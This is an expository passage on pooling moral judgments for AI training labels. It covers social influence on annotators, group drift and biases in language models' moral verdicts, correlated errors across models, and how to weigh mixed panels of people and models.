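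Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a fake first vote. A fake upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average, while other users tended to correct fake downvotes. This is a particular problem for datasets that take each label from the comment with the most upvotes, because an early lead can determine which comment that is. The experiment didn't measure how much visible votes change people's moral verdicts.

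*A normative theory of luck* gives two reasons why people follow visible choices: they may think others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable disagreeing. In either case, what they express can differ from what they privately believe. The top comment may then act like the opinion leader in the earlier model. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the threshold for the share of people who copy the leader as

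1 − 1/(2*p*)

where *p* is the competence of those who don't copy. Above this threshold, a very large crowd repeats the leader's mistakes. For a competence of 0.6, the threshold is only about 17%.

Influence also reduces how much information a thread contains. Russo and colleagues had an average of 32 verdicts per dilemma. If the errors in those verdicts had a correlation of 0.2, the verdicts would be only as informative as about 4.4 independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, but a developer could estimate the influence by showing the same posts to new judges without the comments and comparing the two sets of verdicts.

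### Language models that discuss dilemmas

Developers can also have language models discuss a case before they label it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies exchanged arguments for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgment, and then each gave a final rating in private. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and a higher rating meant that breaking a moral rule for the greater good was more acceptable.

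All six models became more permissive in groups. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how much discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale.

| Model | Odds in a group, relative to the model alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 times (significant only in groups of three) |

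If a model alone rated a sacrifice 5 or higher half the time, doubling the odds would raise that to two thirds. Across all the models, the shift appeared in dilemmas about direct harm, such as Push in the trolley problem, with no significant change in those about indirect harm, such as Switch.

Human groups show a similar shift, and Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study that attributes it to greater attention to consequences. They suggest that some models instead become more impartial, or less concerned about breaking rules. The evidence for greater impartiality is unclear because the text reports an overall increase, but the separate results show a decrease for five of the six models, which is significant for three. Five models did become significantly more willing to accept harm as a means to an end.

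Whether the shift is a correction depends on the moral standard used to judge it. A utilitarian might welcome it, while someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five would say the models had got worse. The experiment had no correct answers that could settle this disagreement. It also gives little reason to think that discussion pooled knowledge, because copies of one model have the same training and read the same dilemma. They could still have noticed arguments that a single copy had missed.

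Developers should treat the shift as shared drift unless there is evidence that the new arguments are better. Adding more groups of the same model wouldn't cancel it, and neither would mixing these six models, since all six moved in the same direction. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Discussion may help people more than it helps some AI models, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. The paper tested panels of three or four judges as a way to supervise AI systems, which is a different task from labeling moral cases.

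### Private verdicts before and after

A developer can keep most of the benefits of both discussion and independence by collecting private verdicts, having several separate groups discuss the case, and then collecting private verdicts again. The first verdicts show what people thought before anyone could influence them. Separate groups prevent one persuasive person from misleading the whole panel, and a private second vote lets people disagree with their group without having to do so openly.

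In the factual experiment by Navajas and colleagues, private second answers were more accurate overall than the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. Averaging five second answers, each from a different group, beat averaging all the initial answers. A developer who has already paid five groups of five should still use all 25 verdicts. In the earlier example, where group members' errors had a correlation of 0.4, those 25 verdicts would be worth about 9.6 independent ones, while one verdict from each group would be worth 5.

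The developer should keep the labels from both rounds and look at what changed. Suppose 60% of annotators say before discussion that it was acceptable for the babysitter to give the medicine, and only 20% do afterward. If those who changed their answers explain that someone told them about the danger, the developer can check the claim, add it to the description, and collect new labels from annotators who haven't joined any discussion. If most of these new annotators still call the act acceptable, the groups may have been responding to an argument that the description leaves out, or to social pressure. The developer can then give the new annotators the strongest arguments from both sides in writing and ask them to judge again in private.

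## Can language models replace human moral annotators?

Collecting private verdicts, holding several discussions and then collecting verdicts again is slow and expensive. Language models are cheap by comparison. Russo and colleagues report that their experiment cost $556 in total. Each of their ten models gave about as many verdicts as the 51,776 that came from Reddit, so a verdict cost roughly a tenth of a cent. The value of collecting many such verdicts on one case depends on how well models judge moral cases and on whether different models make different mistakes.

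### The case for replacement

The best-known evidence in favour is a 2023 study in which Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rate 464 short scenarios from psychology studies. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). In a later study by Dillion's group, people rated the moral reasoning of a newer model, GPT-4o, as slightly more trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's.

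A correlation that high can come from easy cases. Schröder and colleagues reused 30 of the scenarios, with ratings from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People's average ratings were between 2.4 and 3.4 for every good act and between −3.5 and −2.0 for every bad act. Giving all the good acts one positive score and all the bad acts one negative score would produce a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. The four models in the study had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. They could clearly tell good acts from bad ones, but these scenarios can't show whether they could settle a disputed case.

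Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning. People gave an average rating of 2.6 to someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and −1.4 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini gave both campaigns about 3.8. It also rated closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito" almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour. On the reworded scenarios, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 (GPT-3.5) and 0.64 (Llama 3.1). CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama itself. All these models are old by now, and newer ones may well detect such changes in meaning.

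*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick could identify which of five moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, a text expressed. It used roughly 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages that nearly 700 people had already annotated. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the concerns that were present, while annotators missed 52.7%. But the models marked 16.1% of absent concerns as present, compared with 10.1% for annotators.

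Annotators could miss more than half of the concerns, even though the reference standard came largely from annotators, because a concern can count as present when most of them didn't mark it. Skorski and Landowska used a version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which takes account of how rarely people mark a concern that isn't there. With the average error rates above, and a concern that half of all texts express, the odds are about 8 to 5 that it is present when one annotator marks it and two don't. Those two then count as having missed it.

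The algorithm also treated the model under test as an extra annotator, so the model's answers helped set the standard for judging it. This matters most for the news passages, which had only about 1.3 human annotations each. Counting the model as an annotator didn't guarantee it a good score, since GPT-5 mini was close to an average annotator on three of the five concerns in the news. Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to check some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the model on most of them. In one post, a commenter called a therapist's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful", but no annotator had marked any moral concern.

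Models are therefore probably useful for finding moral language that tired annotators overlook. But if fewer than about 15% of texts express a given moral concern, a model's extra false alarms outnumber its extra finds, so an average annotator makes fewer mistakes overall. Finding moral language is also a different task from judging conduct. A model can notice that a comment appeals to loyalty and still be bad at deciding whether loyalty excused a lie.

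### How often do models make the same mistakes?

A developer who replaces a panel of people with one model loses the benefit of pooling. Using a panel of models from different companies helps if the models make mistakes on different cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

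More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared designs. Using better models may therefore make each member of a panel more accurate but reduce the benefit of pooling their judgments. Some of the similarity must come from the questions, because tempting wrong options attract people too. The study didn't measure how often people chose the same wrong options.

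The 60% figure has no equivalent when judges choose only between "wrong" and "acceptable", because two mistaken judges always give the same verdict. The relevant measure there is how often they err on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

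The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The earlier formula for the effective number of judges gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 for nine models, and adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. Results on three other tasks were similar.

| Task | Nine models count as | Panel is right | Best single model is right | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
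| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions account only roughly for some questions being harder for everyone, because the questions are sorted into three groups by how much people disagreed. When Kohli used ten groups in the main test, difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall instead of 6.8%, so a finer measure might explain more.

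Kohli stresses that the panel hardly ever beats its best member. It did beat its average member in the main test, where the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the nine models averaged 67.5%. Pooling gained less than 5 points, but it would have gained more than 26 if the models' errors had been independent.

Two ways of weighting the models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction across the four tasks. In the main test, Dawid and Skene's algorithm lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%, and weights based on each model's known accuracy raised it only to 72.2%. Yuan and colleagues' weighting of models' moral scores relies on agreement in a similar way, so it probably has the same limit.

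Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli also estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors. This estimate is less reliable than the figures for models because Kohli had no fixed panel of ten people to follow across questions. Each artificial panel consisted of ten labels drawn at random from the pooled answers to each question. Answers from ten friends with similar reading habits might be much more alike. A more basic problem also makes the comparison favour people. The correct answer was whatever most of the hundred people said, so a mistake that most people made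 was counted as correct and could never appear as a shared human error.

Correlated errors also turned up in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

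Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions. Part of the 0.77 also comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. If three forecasters all gave 50% to a series of fair coin tosses, they would all be off by half in the same direction on every toss, so their errors would be perfectly correlated although none of them had made a mistake. The figure therefore reflects both shared bias and outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

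Of these three studies, only Kim and colleagues' included moral questions. Their multiple-choice questions came from a general test called MMLU, which has sections on moral scenarios and moral disputes. Those sections make up less than a tenth of the test, and the 60% is an average over all its subjects. The three studies give a developer good reason to be suspicious of a panel of models, but these figures don't show how strongly models' moral errors are correlated.

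### Do models share moral errors?

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset. A rough calculation from the results shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label 88% to 89% of the time. These models, all released before 2026, are the newest in any of the moral tests described here.

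Each of the three models missed the majority label on about 11% of cases, and pairs of models agreed with each other 91.2% of the time. With two possible labels per case, a pair therefore missed the majority label together on about 7% of cases. If their misses had been independent, a pair would have missed it together on about 1.3% of cases and agreed about 80% of the time. The correlation between their misses is about 0.56, so the three models count as about 1.4 independent judges.

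This calculation uses published averages and probably overstates how many errors the models share. The majority of three people is sometimes wrong by chance, and good models would then all disagree with it, which the calculation would count as a shared error. Someone would have to examine those cases to find out whether the models or the people were mistaken.

Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models why they called an act wrong, letting them pick from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. If one judge picks harm and honesty and another picks only harm, their overlap is one half, because they share one of the two principles mentioned. For everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of the leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model. The models' reasons were therefore much more alike than people's were. Machidon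 and colleagues point out that a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. Still, judges who and models that reach the same verdict for different reasons may well disagree about other cases, such as a promise broken politely, if the model objects to disrespect and the person to a breach of trust.

*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. When doing the most good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good.

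Omission bias isn't clearly a mistake, so a stronger form of it might or might not make the models' verdicts worse. A bias toward answering "no" is much easier to call an error. In a follow-up with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however Cheung and colleagues phrased the question. People didn't show this tendency. For example, if a woman finds out that her brother is cheating on his taxes, a model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether she should report him and when asked whether she should keep quiet.

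If most models in a panel lean toward "no", the result of their vote depends on how the question is worded. A developer can ask each question a second time with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped and compare the answers, much as she would vary the wording for human annotators. She should also vary the layout, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier claims about models' moral views don't hold up.

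Models can also share a bias with people. For *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a new story in which a delivery vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. Some judges read that a person was driving, and others read that the vehicle drove itself. Both groups rated blame from 1 to 10.

| Judges | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the driverless vehicle |
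|---|---|---|
| 259 people in China | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's. Because Chu and colleagues wrote the story for the study, the models can't have remembered how people had answered it. But the comparison isn't a clean test of prejudice against machines, because the question about the driverless vehicle asked about the driving system and its manufacturer together, and a judge might reasonably expect more of a company than of one driver. The pattern also didn't hold for four older stories about bad luck on the road. Both models tended to hold the driverless car less responsible than a human driver in those stories, while Americans in an earlier study had held it more responsible.

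### Where people disagree

A panel of models also has trouble reproducing the variety of people's verdicts. Russo and colleagues tested ten models on their 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit: GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, DBRX, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5 72B. When they pooled the verdicts from all the models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts still differed from people's by an average of 22 percentage points. The gap for the best single models was 25 points, or 23 by another of the paper's figures. On the most divisive dilemmas, the pooled verdicts were still off by about 30 points, because even the best models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

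Some of this 22-point gap would exist even if the models imitated people perfectly. Two random groups of 32 people (the average number of verdicts per dilemma) would differ by about 8 points on such a mixture of cases, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help. The gap was 27 to 29 points, slightly larger than for the best models without such instructions. Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values.

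Russo and colleagues reduced the gap to 8 points, about the gap expected between two random groups of people. Before each verdict, they gave the model a few values to consider. They drew these at random, according to how often people mentioned them when discussing that kind of dilemma. But the values came from human comments in the same dataset, so the result can't show that models could do without human annotators. A fairer test would use values from some dilemmas to predict people's verdicts on others.

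These results suggest that replacing human annotators is least risky when nearly everyone would condemn an act. A model will probably give the same label, so a developer gains little by paying five people to provide it. On cases that divide people, a panel of models would replace their disagreement with the answer models usually give.

### Two ways to lose independence without noticing

A developer may mistake repeated chats with one model for many judges. Chu and colleagues, for example, treated every new chat with the same model as an "independent participant". This is common in such experiments, and it does measure how much a model's answers vary from chat to chat. But averaging a hundred chats with GPT-4 is like averaging a hundred answers from one person. It reduces only the error that varies from chat to chat.

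A model's repeated ratings often contain little random error for averaging to reduce. Schröder and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each scenario ten times. On 27 of the 30 original scenarios, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2 or less, while the standard deviations of people's ratings ranged from 1.0 to 2.4. The model's ratings varied most for a scenario in which someone gives away his coat on a cold day. The published average and spread are consistent with nine ratings near 3.8 and one of −4, which looks like a slip. Using the median would remove its effect. On the other scenarios, asking ten times gave little more information than asking once.

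GPT-4's ratings varied little between chats, which can make a bias look bigger than it is when measured in standard deviations. By that measure, GPT-4's extra blame for the driverless vehicle was about five times people's (3.05 against 0.59), but on the rating scale it was only about twice as large.

Human annotators can also lose their independence by consulting a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. That estimate is old and comes from one small experiment. These workers may also have had more reason to seek help, since summarising is more work than choosing between two labels. There seems to be no comparable figure for moral labels, but developers shouldn't assume that the rate is zero.

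The earlier model of an opinion leader applies here, with the chatbot as the leader. Suppose each of five annotators is right 70% of the time when she judges for herself, but on any case has a one-in-three chance of copying the same chatbot. Without copying, the majority is right 84% of the time. With copying, it is right 44% of the time when the chatbot is wrong and 94% of the time when the chatbot is right.

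If the chatbot is right on 85% of cases, the labels improve overall, from 84% to 87%, but the remaining errors now cluster on the cases that the chatbot gets wrong. A developer who used the labels to test that chatbot would give it credit for its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when one model graded others. The grading model marked their answers as correct whenever they shared its errors.

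Annotators who copy a chatbot would also be hard to catch. They would pass most attention checks and agree with one another, so Dawid and Skene's algorithm might well rate them as the most reliable people on the panel. Asking them to judge a case again wouldn't expose them, because the chatbot would usually give the same answer. A developer could put the cases to several chatbots and look for annotators who match one of them even where it disagrees with most other people. A close match on ordinary cases wouldn't show copying, since honest annotators match chatbots there too.

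### Panels of people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a mixed panel could be better than either group alone. Kohli calls this an open question, and none of the studies discussed here tested it on moral cases. The formula for the variance of an average shows that the answer depends on how large the judges' errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

Suppose five people and nine models rate how bad an act is, and all their errors have the same variance. The people's errors correlate with one another at 0.2, and the models' errors at 0.39, as in Kohli's main test. On their own, the five people then count as 2.8 independent judges and the nine models as 2.2. The table shows how many independent judges the two groups count as together.

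| Correlation between a person's error and a model's | All 14 judges count equally | People and models each get half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Giving each group half the weight works better, because otherwise the nine models, which are very similar, outweigh the five people, who are more varied. Adding the models helps even when their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with people's. But adding five more people instead would make the panel equivalent to 3.6 independent judges, so the models are the better addition only if their errors are less correlated with people's, or if the developer can't afford the extra people.

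Adding models is more likely to make the pooled judgment worse when there are already many human annotators. A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.8 independent judges. If the developer gave half the weight to the nine models, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was 0.2, the combined pool would be worth only 3.8.

These figures leave out any bias that is the same on every case. If harmful omissions are as bad as harmful acts, people may rate them too leniently by, say, 0.5 points and models by 0.8. If each judge's remaining errors have a variance of 1, the five people's average has an expected squared error of 0.61. Giving the models half the weight, with a correlation of 0.1 between the groups, raises it to 0.68. The models reduce the random error, but their stronger bias adds more squared error than that removes. On cases where the models' bias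 is in the opposite direction to people's, mixing would reduce both the bias and the random error.

A developer could use models to decide which cases people should review, rather than giving the models a vote. In Kohli's main test, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 29 of those. The other 681 items contained 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Sending only those 681 to people would reduce the number of human labels needed by about a third, but would leave 29 errors unreviewed.

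Those 29 are the ones a shared bias is most likely to produce, and there could be many more of them with moral cases. So the developer should also send people a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, without showing them the models' verdicts. If the human majority disagreed with the models on 20 of 200 such cases, she could expect it to disagree with roughly a tenth of all the unanimous labels. She could then look for what the disputed cases have in common, such as harm by omission or a question phrased so that "no" was the easy answer, and have people label every case of that kind.
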